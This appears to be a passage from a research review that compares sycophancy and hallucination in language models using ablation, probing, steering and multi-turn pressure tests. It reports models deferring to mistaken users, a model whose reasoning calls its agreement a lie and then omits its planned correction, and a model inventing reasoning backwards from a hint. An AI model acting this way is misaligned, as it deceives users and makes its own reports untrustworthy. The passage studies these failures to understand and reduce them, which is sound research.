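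The model may also be treating any claim in its prompt as evidence, rather than deferring to the user. Wang and colleagues found that opinions in the first person ("I believe") produced on average 13.6% more sycophancy than the same opinions attributed to somebody else ("they believe"), so the speaker makes some difference. Claims of expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes a sharper test, which varies whether the user can see the answer. Hiding the answer should change the model's behavior if it is going along without judging the user right, but not if it has taken the claim as evidence.

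### A signal that the user is wrong

Pandey asks more directly whether a model detects the user's mistake. A model might show "blind agreement", having learned to please without distinguishing right users from wrong ones, or it might register the error and agree anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation, based on twelve open models from five companies, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

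Pandey gave each model two kinds of prompt, built from separate sets of quiz questions. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the judging prompts, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false, and no user has expressed a view. Half of the answers in each set are wrong. Pandey then scored every attention head on each task:

importance = length of (head's average output for wrong answers − its average output for right answers)

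A head whose output is the same in both cases scores zero. For a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N from each ranking, so two unrelated rankings would share about one head. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 were the same for both tasks. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the smallest overlap, with 16 of its top 40 the same. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

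Some overlap is expected, because any two tasks that involve evaluating a sentence will use some of the same machinery. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was still 13 heads with a different factual task that required the model to judge correctness, but only 5 with a version that did not. A finer comparison of internal features in Llama 3.1 8B was less clear-cut. Of the 100 features most closely tied to sycophancy, 41 were also among the top 100 for false statements, but 24 were among the top 100 for telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

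A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer, so Pandey ranked the heads again in three models by their causal effect, copying one head's output at a time from a run with a right answer into a run with a wrong one. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4, Pandey also measured how much each connection between heads contributed to agreeing with a wrong user, judging false statements and lying on instruction. Connections that contributed more to one of these also tended to contribute more to the others, with correlations above 0.97.

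### Why silencing the signal produces more agreement

Pandey then switched off the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B. The model went from agreeing with wrong users 28% of the time to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%.

Removing heads involved in sycophancy makes a model more sycophantic because these heads carry information that the stated answer is wrong. That information pushes the model towards "no", while other parts of the model push it towards "yes". Pandey also found that, in Gemma, one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Switching off other heads with equally large output weights shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" less than a sixth as much as switching off the sycophancy heads.

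This also explains an apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who made models less sycophantic by switching heads off. They point out that Pandey found heads by contrasting wrong opinions with right ones, which picks out heads that respond to whether an opinion is true. The heads that Chen and colleagues switched off carry the answer the user prefers. Removing the information that Sydney is wrong should increase agreement, and removing the information that the user wants Sydney should reduce it.

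The stable accuracy suggests that the ablation didn't simply erase Gemma's knowledge. The model could still tell true statements from false ones when asked outright, so it probably lost the link between recognising an error and contradicting the user.

The ablation shows what prevents agreement in the 72% of cases where Gemma ordinarily disagrees. In the other 28%, the signal may have been weak or absent, which would mean Gemma agreed without detecting the error. Pandey's head ranking averages over both kinds of case, so none of this evidence establishes that Gemma detects the error when it ordinarily agrees.

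Pandey also doesn't describe using neutral questions to check which answers a model knew. If Gemma guessed blindly whenever it didn't know, its 69% accuracy on true-or-false questions would mean that it knew about 38% of the answers and guessed the other 62%, getting half of those right. Most of the wrong opinions it accepted could therefore be ones it didn't know enough to correct.

Qwen3 8B provides better evidence that a model can register an error and still agree. It agreed with the mistaken user in every test case. Yet when Pandey trained a probe on the model's activations to tell wrong opinions from right ones, the probe could also tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85.

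The same model also produced the most awkward result. Switching off its shared heads made it agree with wrong users 61 points less often, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy stayed at exactly 50%, but that is the score expected from guessing on a true-or-false test, so it can't show that the ablation left any knowledge intact. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, is more informative because its accuracy was above chance and fell only from 68.5% to 67.5%. But Gemma 2 2B is the only model for which Pandey reports both a rise in agreement after switching off the heads and an above-chance accuracy that stayed the same.

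The effect also becomes harder to attribute to particular heads as models grow. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the output of all 57 shared heads with its average raised agreement by 3.5 points, an effect no clearer than that of doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to spare pathways that take over in large models. Removing the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones had a clearer effect, raising agreement by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma 2 27B.

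Pandey also looked for a late override by comparing cases in which a model gave in with cases in which it resisted. In two small models, the gap between these cases was widest before the final layer and then narrowed, which Pandey interprets as a correct judgement followed by an override. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was widest at the final layer, so the comparison showed no separate override stage. Even in the small models, the gap alone does not show that the model leaned towards the right answer before giving in.

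### Training that changes the behaviour and leaves the signal

Pandey compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share the same base and differ only in their later training. The last column shows how much agreement rose when Pandey removed the direction for wrong opinions.

| Model | Agrees with wrong user | Top heads shared by the two tasks | Rise after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
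| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 57 of 72 | 10.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5% | 51 of 72 | 27 points |

Sycophancy fell to less than a tenth of its earlier rate, but most of the shared heads remained. Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit without removing it, and warns that prompts that restore the path to agreement could bring the behaviour back.

"Masks" is a misleading word for this, because the circuit carries the information that the user is wrong. A model needs that information to correct users reliably, even after training has reduced its sycophancy. The larger rise in Llama 3.3 suggests that the newer model relies on this information more. But that can't explain the whole improvement, because with the direction removed, Llama 3.3 agreed with wrong users about 30.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Llama 3.1. The newer training probably also weakened the tendency to agree.

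Sycophancy can also become more common while the heads stay much the same. When developers used preference training to turn Mistral 7B into a chat model called Zephyr, sycophancy became 3.6 times as common. The correlation between how important each head is for sycophancy and how important it is for judging statements hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.848.

Pandey then ran a controlled version of the comparison, training Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 pairs of replies to prefer correcting users who were wrong and agreeing with users who were right. Including users who were right kept the models from learning to disagree with everyone. As a placebo, Pandey trained other copies of the models on the same prompts but randomly shuffled the preferred and rejected replies.

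Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A probe trained on wrong and right opinions detected false statements about as well as before. Its AUROC changed by 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma, both within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The placebo changed the scores by at most 0.002.

These experiments support the view's distinction between knowing and agreeing. Training changed how often the models gave in without noticeably changing how well a probe could detect falsehood in them. The experiments didn't measure hallucination, so they can't show whether the same training would have changed how often the models invented answers.

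### A push towards agreement in a single layer

If knowledge and deference are separate, researchers should be able to weaken deference on its own. Noël reports doing this in *Belief Without Justification* by editing one weight matrix, the grid of numbers a layer uses to transform its input. Any weight matrix amplifies some directions more than others. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, sycophancy depended on the most strongly amplified directions of a single feed-forward matrix. Weakening those directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

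The edit failed only in Mistral 7B. Noël had predicted this from the model's weights, where no layer had a sufficiently concentrated direction. The correct prediction makes it less likely that a large edit of any kind would have reduced sycophancy in any model.

In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël describes the result as a tension between truthfulness and compliance that instruction tuning creates in the same weights. If the two share weights, it will often be impossible to edit one without affecting the other. Noël found that strong versions of the edit also affected the models' other abilities, although one small model, Gemma 4 E2B, became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning. Pandey, Chen and colleagues, and Genadi and colleagues all worked with attention heads instead. Heads may pass the user's opinion to a feed-forward layer that acts on it, but none of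 these studies traced the whole path.

### Reasoning that keeps the right answer

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, which offers a more direct way to check whether they have the correct information. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is confidently mistaken and never gives in. The opening questions contained false premises, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. The simulated user raised a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns.

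A model counted as having collapsed only if it asserted the false claim unconditionally as its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every model, including itself, so its own figures may be biased. A human checker agreed with its verdicts on 86% of 50 sampled replies. The table gives percentages of 100 questions, except in the last column, which gives the share of collapses in which the model's reasoning at that turn still included the correct position.

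| Model | No correction in first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Correct position still in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 | reasoning not visible |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 | 83 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 37 | 57 | 88 | 65 |

In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek first explained correctly that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It held that position for many turns before giving in to the user at turn 12. Its reasoning at that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user and that sycophancy is not due to ignorance.

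The collapse figures include questions on which the model never gave the correction. DeepSeek had only eight of these, and leaving them out makes little difference. The correct position still appeared in its reasoning in 81% to 90% of the remaining collapses, depending on how many of the eight also contained it. The exclusion matters much more for Olmo, because 37 of its 88 collapses were of this kind.

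Olmo's figures also show that a bad first reply doesn't always mean the model didn't know the correct position. Its reasoning contained the correct position in 57 collapses, but only 51 collapses came after a correct first reply. So in at least six cases, the model had the correct position in its reasoning but didn't state it in its first reply, before the user had applied any pressure.

When a fact appears in the reasoning, that is still weaker evidence than it looks. By turn 12 the model has usually stated the correction several times, so it can repeat the correction from the conversation whether or not it still treats it as true. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model reached its reply. Cases in which the model explicitly calls its agreement a lie are better evidence.

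Emotional appeals provide some indirect support. The model's position weakened in 44.3% of turns that used one, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments and 21.6% for plain disagreement. An appeal to feelings contains no information about traffic lights, so it would be unlikely to sway a model that was only filling a gap in its knowledge. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

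*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes a similar case that didn't involve a long argument. A model worked out that the answer to a problem was 15 and wrote that the hint in the prompt was incorrect because it left out the negative values and zero. It then gave the hint's answer as its final answer.

### How a model settles whether it can answer

The view that hallucination fills a gap in knowledge requires an explanation of how a model with nothing to recall ends up answering. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an explanation in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

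They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. For each direction, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. They kept the directions that separated the two groups well for all four kinds of entity. One direction was active on names such as Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent song "Turquoise Submarine". They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the direction for unknown names was active more often on these too.

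These directions affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the direction for unknown names to its activations, it declined to answer almost every time. It even declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Adding the direction for known names changed the overall rate less, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to answer questions about.

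The interventions were about twice the size of the activations they modified, though Ferrando and colleagues also tried random directions for comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found one way the directions influence recall. When a model looks up a fact, certain attention heads move information from the name to the point where the model writes its answer. These heads attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. Adding the direction for unknown names made them attend less even to a familiar name, so the direction seems to affect both whether the model answers and whether it can recall the fact.

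*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a somewhat different arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A signal meaning "can't answer" is on by default, and a familiar name switches it off. If the name is unfamiliar, the signal stays on and the model says it doesn't know. The paper suggests that many hallucinations happen when the signal switches off when it should stay on.

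This would explain why models invent facts about real people and places as well as imaginary ones. Suppose a scientist's name appeared often in a model's training data, but the model never learned which university she attended. The name is familiar enough to switch off the default, because the mechanism depends on whether the model recognises the name, not on whether it knows the particular fact. The model then has to produce a university without having one to recall.

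The evidence from Claude consists of selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues studied a substitute model that is easier to interpret, then tested their conclusions on the original. They report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it causes a hallucination.

### Working backwards from a hint

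The same study includes a case of sycophancy that doesn't involve overriding a right answer. The researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint about the result, and Claude replied with a plausible argument that led to the hinted answer. Anthropic says the experiment caught the model "in the act" of making up its reasoning. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the trace showed no real calculation behind the explanation, which the model had built backwards from the hint.

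Suppose, for example, that the last step of a problem is to multiply some quantity by 5, and the user suggests that the result is 20. A model that can't calculate the quantity can divide 20 by 5, write that the quantity is 4, and then multiply by 5 to reach 20. The reply looks like an independent check of the user's answer, but the model derived the 4 from that answer.

This case doesn't fit the proposed division. The model defers to the user, which makes it sycophantic, but there is no sign that it ever had the right answer. The hint fills a gap in its knowledge, and the model invents the steps that lead to the hint. The model in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* had solved its problem before giving the hint as its answer. The two failures look alike to the user, although only the second overrides an answer the model had already worked out.

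### Whether hallucination also overrides something

Pandey's experiments compare sycophancy with judging false statements rather than with hallucination. A model needs some knowledge of Australia to judge whether Sydney is its capital, but it can invent a capital for Velmora without any knowledge of the place. The overlap between heads is therefore evidence that a model uses its knowledge of errors when it responds to mistaken users, but not that hallucination works differently.

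Ferrando and colleagues give a reason to doubt that hallucination merely fills a gap. They took questions that a chat model had answered rather than declined, and searched its activations just before each answer for directions that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier, smaller Gemma model, the best direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction responds to passages about unknown or undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. So the model answered even though its activations contained some indication that it didn't know the answer.

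Hallucination may resemble sycophancy more than this view allows. A sycophantic model fails to act on a signal that the user is wrong, and a hallucinating model may fail to act on a signal that it doesn't know the answer. They would still override different things, because "Canberra" is an answer the model could have given about Australia's capital, while "I don't know" is a judgement about its own knowledge. But if both failures involve ignoring such a signal, the gap in knowledge explains only why the hallucinating model has no true answer to give, not why it answers at all. Models also sometimes get neutral questions wrong that they can answer correctly, and in those cases there is no gap to fill.

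It is not yet known whether the two signals are connected, but two fairly simple experiments would help to settle this. Researchers could switch off Pandey's shared heads and count how often the model invents facts about unknown entities. They could also strengthen the direction for unknown names and see whether the model gives in more easily to a mistaken user. The view requires a double dissociation, in which the first change affects only sycophancy and the second affects only hallucination. Neither Pandey nor Ferrando and colleagues ran such a test. It would have to include large models, because most of the work on sycophantic circuits uses models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Pandey's own results became less clear at 70 billion.

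## The view that neither is a single failure

Asking whether sycophancy and hallucination are the same failure assumes that each is one thing. If each label covers several mechanisms, the question has no single answer. For example, a model's changing its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" might have a lot in common with recalling the wrong date, and very little with repeating a user's wrong answer.

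The variety of behaviours in Ye and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't establish this view, because one mechanism can produce many behaviours. Supporting it requires evidence from inside models that divides factual sycophancy or hallucination itself. Showing that flattery is separate from factual sycophancy doesn't change the comparison between factual sycophancy and hallucination. Chen and colleagues' results are more relevant, because they found partly different heads for bare doubt and for a stated wrong answer. Most of the other evidence separates factual sycophancy from something else.

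### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user. They found each direction by comparing average activations.

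In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The early layers seem to represent only whether the reply agrees with the user, while later layers also represent whether the agreement is correct.

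Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered each behaviour in turn. The table shows how much the steered behaviour changed, in percentage points averaged over all layers. The figures in brackets are the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
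| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The steering was less selective in harder tests. On TruthfulQA questions where the user suggests an answer, the sycophancy direction still changed sycophantic agreement at least 4.5 times as much as anything else. In longer conversations built on a false assumption, it made the model stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions caused similar numbers of extra reversals in the model's position (0.14 and 0.10).

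Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement are functionally independent. A simpler account fits most of the same results. Suppose the activations contain two unrelated signals, one of strength *a* for agreeing with the user and one of strength *t* for the answer being true. Genuine agreement combines agreement with truth, and sycophantic agreement combines it with falsehood. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the cosine between the two directions is

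(a² − t²) ÷ (a² + t²).

Before the model has computed what is true, *t* is near 0 and the cosine is near 1. When the signals are equally strong, the cosine is 0. The cosine would fall to the observed 0.07 if the truth signal grew to about 93% of the agreement signal's strength.

This account also predicts that steering will be selective. Adding the sycophancy direction pushes the model towards agreement and away from truth. Both effects favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. The experiments therefore show that the model distinguishes right agreement from wrong, but not that sycophantic agreement has its own mechanism. The evidence on praise is stronger, because the praise direction is at right angles to both the truth and agreement directions, so a combination of those two can't explain it.

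*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports signs of a shared agreement signal in Llama 3 8B. Buchan tested for deference by putting both sides of each topic to the model in separate conversations, to see whether it would agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering the model away from agreement in general cut its agreement by 89% on topics where it had deferred to both sides, and by 14% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement rates before steering were similar, at 93% and 96% respectively.

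The activations for sycophantic and genuine agreement occupied different regions, with a similarity of 0.15 compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same data. The steering direction overlapped equally with both. Six of the seven topics on which the model deferred were matters of opinion, so the regions may separate opinions from facts rather than sycophancy from genuine agreement. If they do separate the two kinds of agreement, this looks like good evidence that a model can represent a distinction that a simple intervention cannot exploit.

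### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues compared factual and opinion sycophancy directly. They had GPT-5-mini write conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion and an assistant disagrees. The user then objects with a phrase such as "That's not correct", and the model under test replies. The researchers used the replies to build a probe and a steering direction for each kind of sycophancy, then tested each probe and direction on the other kind.

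In the table, the probe and word-count columns give AUROC. The word-count classifier used only the text of the replies. The steering columns give the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Model and kind of sycophancy | Probe, same kind | Probe, other kind | Word counts | Steering, same kind | Steering, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 68 | 64 |
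| Gemma 3 12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, a direction found from one kind of sycophancy worked almost equally well on the other, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.84. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11 and steering transferred much less well. This fits Pandey's finding that opinion agreement uses many of the same heads but a different direction.

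The probe results are weak evidence, because counting words worked nearly as well. Sycophantic replies of both kinds often contain stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right", and in Gemma the probes may have transferred by detecting those. The steering results are more convincing because they measure changes in the model's behavior. But Llama doesn't show a clean double dissociation, because the opinion direction changed factual sycophancy by 11 points, half as much as the factual direction did. Factual steering was also weak and uneven in Llama, which Baez and colleagues suspect is due to accidental features of their data.

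The distinction had some practical value in Llama. With one combined direction, Baez and colleagues could reduce factual sycophancy to no lower than 11% and opinion sycophancy to no lower than 14% without spoiling the replies. Applying the two directions separately lowered these rates to 9% and 7%.

If Gemma has one mechanism for both kinds of sycophancy and Llama has two, then whether sycophancy is a single failure depends on the model. Its relationship to hallucination could also vary between models, in which case a result from one model would be weak evidence about another.

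Baez and colleagues also trained a probe to tell factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy. It scored 1.00 in both models, including Gemma, where steering along either direction affected both kinds. A similar probe scored at least 0.99 on replies that weren't sycophantic, so these probes were probably detecting whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion. A probe can therefore perfectly separate two behaviours that depend on largely the same mechanism.

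### Three styles of giving way

*Gotta Catch them all* proposes three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. Its main evidence is perfect separability. Gemma 2 9B responded to 948 situations in which someone faces social pressure to agree, while playing either a character with one of these motives or a neutral character.

GPT-4o-mini then classified each reply by the character that had written it, choosing from five characters, including a deliberately blunt one added as a control. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The study calls this a text-only classifier, but GPT-4o-mini was prompted with instructions, not trained on the replies, so a purpose-built classifier might do better. Probes on the model's activations identified the mode every time from layer 14 onwards.

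This comparison is unfair to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, because it received only the reply, whereas the probes read activations from the end of the prompt, after the model had processed a description of its character. Each mode had one description, used word for word in every situation, so anyone who could see the prompts would also identify the mode every time. The perfect score shows that the activations encoded which description the prompt contained, information the model needed to play the part.

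The study tried to rule this out with 80 scenarios without character descriptions. In 60 of them, the situation itself was meant to bring out a mode. One set involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, another a chance of reward or recognition, and the third a hostile person who might retaliate. New probes separated the three sets with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But the sets also differ in subject matter, and the study didn't test how well wording alone would separate them. The paper notes that the separation may reflect patterns in the text of the situations.

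A better test is to apply probes trained on the character descriptions to these new scenarios. Applied directly at layer 18, they scored 35%, when guessing would give 33%. Correcting for the constant shift in activations that a character description causes raised accuracy to 58% at layer 18 and to a peak of 82% at layer 22. This is the best evidence that the modes extend beyond one set of prompts, but the two sets share themes. For example, the approval-seeking character wants recognition and belonging, and the matching scenarios offer recognition, promotion or belonging.

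Other results from the same study suggest that the three modes share a mechanism. All three shifted the activations along a common main direction. Of 96 attention heads examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, but none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The study's situations also have little to do with factual error. In one, a patient has doubts about her treatment but hesitates to raise them after a doctor compliments her. Even if the three modes are real, they may be ways of being tactful that don't arise when a user says the capital of Australia is Sydney.

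### Whether hallucination divides too

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied one method to both failures. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders and grouped those that were active on similar material. This gave 270 clusters in Gemma 2 2B, and a language model labelled each with a function, such as "Country Identification". The researchers then compared the clusters' activity in good and bad answers.

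For hallucination, Sun and colleagues compared TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions with NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions. The "Country Identification" cluster was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA (by 39.3 units) but more active in true answers on NQ-Open (by 39.7). A cluster labelled "Binary Fact-Check" was also more active in true answers on TruthfulQA. They conclude that the model fails to check misleading associations on TruthfulQA and to coordinate its recall of facts on NQ-Open.

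The wording of true and false answers in each set may explain some of the contrast more simply, because Sun and colleagues measured activity over the words of the answer itself. A true answer to a question about a misconception often denies something, while the false answer may name a country or a celebrity. On plain factual questions, the right answer is often a name.

Sun and colleagues analysed sycophancy in the same way, comparing independent replies with replies that had shifted towards the user, and describe it as a "distributed weakening of independent judgment". In sycophancy, clusters concerned with controlling the output changed more than clusters concerned with knowledge, while in hallucination the knowledge clusters changed more. This supports a distinction between overriding knowledge and lacking it, although hallucination itself seems to take more than one form. The support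 is tentative because a language model decided which clusters counted as control and which as knowledge, and the difference for sycophancy was not significant when they compared broader abilities instead of clusters. Most of their analysis also used a base model rather than an assistant.

Testing whether a detector trained on one kind of hallucination works on another would be more informative than comparing labels. Sun and colleagues trained and tested their detectors separately on each of six question sets, so their results don't show whether a detector would transfer. They also chose which clusters to strengthen or suppress separately for each set, so the accuracy gains don't show that one intervention would help with several kinds of hallucination.

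Gao and colleagues' H-Neuron classifiers provide a partial test of whether failed recall and invention are the same failure. The classifiers were trained on failed recall of trivia and transferred to invented entities in most models, though not in Llama 3.1 8B. The two failures therefore seem to share a signal in some models but not in others, much like factual and opinion sycophancy.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns models that contradict a text they were given. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report whether a detector trained on failed recall also works on summaries that contradict their source. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a signal that a name is unfamiliar, such as the one Ferrando and colleagues found, would help little when a model misreports a document about a famous person. Baez and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about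 whether models represent truth in one general way or in separate ways for different kinds of statement.

### A shared cause further upstream

Supporters of the one-failure view can accept all these divisions and still argue that the failures have a common source. Different directions late in a network may look like separate mechanisms but develop from a single earlier signal, such as a general readiness to satisfy the user. Depending on what the user says, that readiness could lead a model to repeat a wrong answer, back down when doubted or name a capital for Velmora.

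Vennemeyer and colleagues' results give this reply some support. In the early layers, they found nearly identical directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, and removing the genuine-agreement directions made sycophantic agreement harder to detect. In later layers, the same removal had little effect. But the early signal is common to right and wrong agreement, so it isn't a signal of failure. Steering also began to change behaviour only around layer 20, so it is unclear whether the early signal causes anything. A neutral question contains no claim to agree with, so any source that sycophancy shares with hallucination would have to be broader than agreement.

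An experiment to settle this would need to produce several kinds of sycophancy and several kinds of factual hallucination in the same model. Each kind would need to be matched with correct replies on the same topics and in similar wording, and a text-only classifier would measure how well the remaining differences in wording predict the failure. Researchers could then find the early direction most closely tied to one kind of failure, remove it, and count how often the other kinds still occur. The table shows what might happen if they removed the direction for backing down when doubted.

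| If this is true | Adopts a stated wrong answer | Backs down under doubt | Misremembers a fact | Describes an invented entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures come from one tendency | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| Sycophancy and hallucination are separate | falls | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| The mechanisms cut across the labels | unchanged | falls | falls | unchanged |

The last row is only one of several patterns that would support the view that neither sycophancy nor factual hallucination is a single failure. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each kind of failure, compare the results with those from removing random directions, and check that the model's correct answers stayed correct.

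Researchers would also need to repeat the removal in the later layers. If late removals each reduced one failure while an early removal reduced all four, the failures would have separate late mechanisms and a shared earlier cause. If early removals also reduced only one failure each, the case for a shared cause inside the network would be much weaker, though redundant pathways could still hide one.

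## Errors that fit both descriptions

Comparing the two failures in one model requires clear examples of each, but many errors aren't clear examples of either. A model may get a neutral question wrong even though it is able to answer correctly, or adopt a user's claim because it has no better information. It may accept a false premise and then invent the details, or repeat a falsehood from a document it was given. The three views lead to different expectations about these errors.

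### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models sometimes hallucinate even when they have the answer, which is hard to explain if hallucination fills a gap in knowledge. Over-compliance doesn't easily explain these errors either. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia without hinting at an answer would be at least as happy with Canberra as with any other city, so a readiness to please doesn't explain a wrong answer. The errors are easiest to explain if neither label names a single failure, because some hallucinations can then come from failed recall and others from ignorance.

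How common these errors are depends on what counts as knowing. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a fairly strict test. They asked three small models each question six times and counted the answer as known only if all six replies were right, and as unknown if none was. They dropped the rest. They then asked the known questions again with changed prompts. One prompt told the model to be entirely factual and precise. Another, which contained typos, described a weak student called Bob taking a hard test. The harshest included three wrong answers to other questions.

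The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong in the milder versions and 11% to 24% wrong in the harshest. After being told to be factual, Llama 3.1 8B changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The models may not have reliably known some of these answers, since a model that is right nine times in ten will answer correctly six times in a row 53% of the time. Still, a further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, compared with at most 3.2% of those on unknown questions.

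Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used a much less strict test. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and amounts of randomness. They called the original error a semantic illusion if any attempt gave the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and the model expressed doubt about the remaining 2%.

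One right answer among so many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%. A model guessing with a 2% chance of success would be right at least once in 30 independent tries 45% of the time. Still, the division reflects a real difference. Seven correction methods that rely on signs of uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 4% of the confabulations.

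When Kim and colleagues added a version of the instructions that said "If uncertain, say: I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4%, and questions on which the model expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions hardly changed. So when the models could not produce the right answer, they could usually express some doubt, but had not done so when the instructions demanded an answer. This matches the over-compliance view's prediction, though only for errors that come from gaps in knowledge. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a single expression of doubt in any attempt removed a question from the confabulation group.

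Gaps in knowledge explain fewer of the errors in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted the fact as recalled only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the article. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

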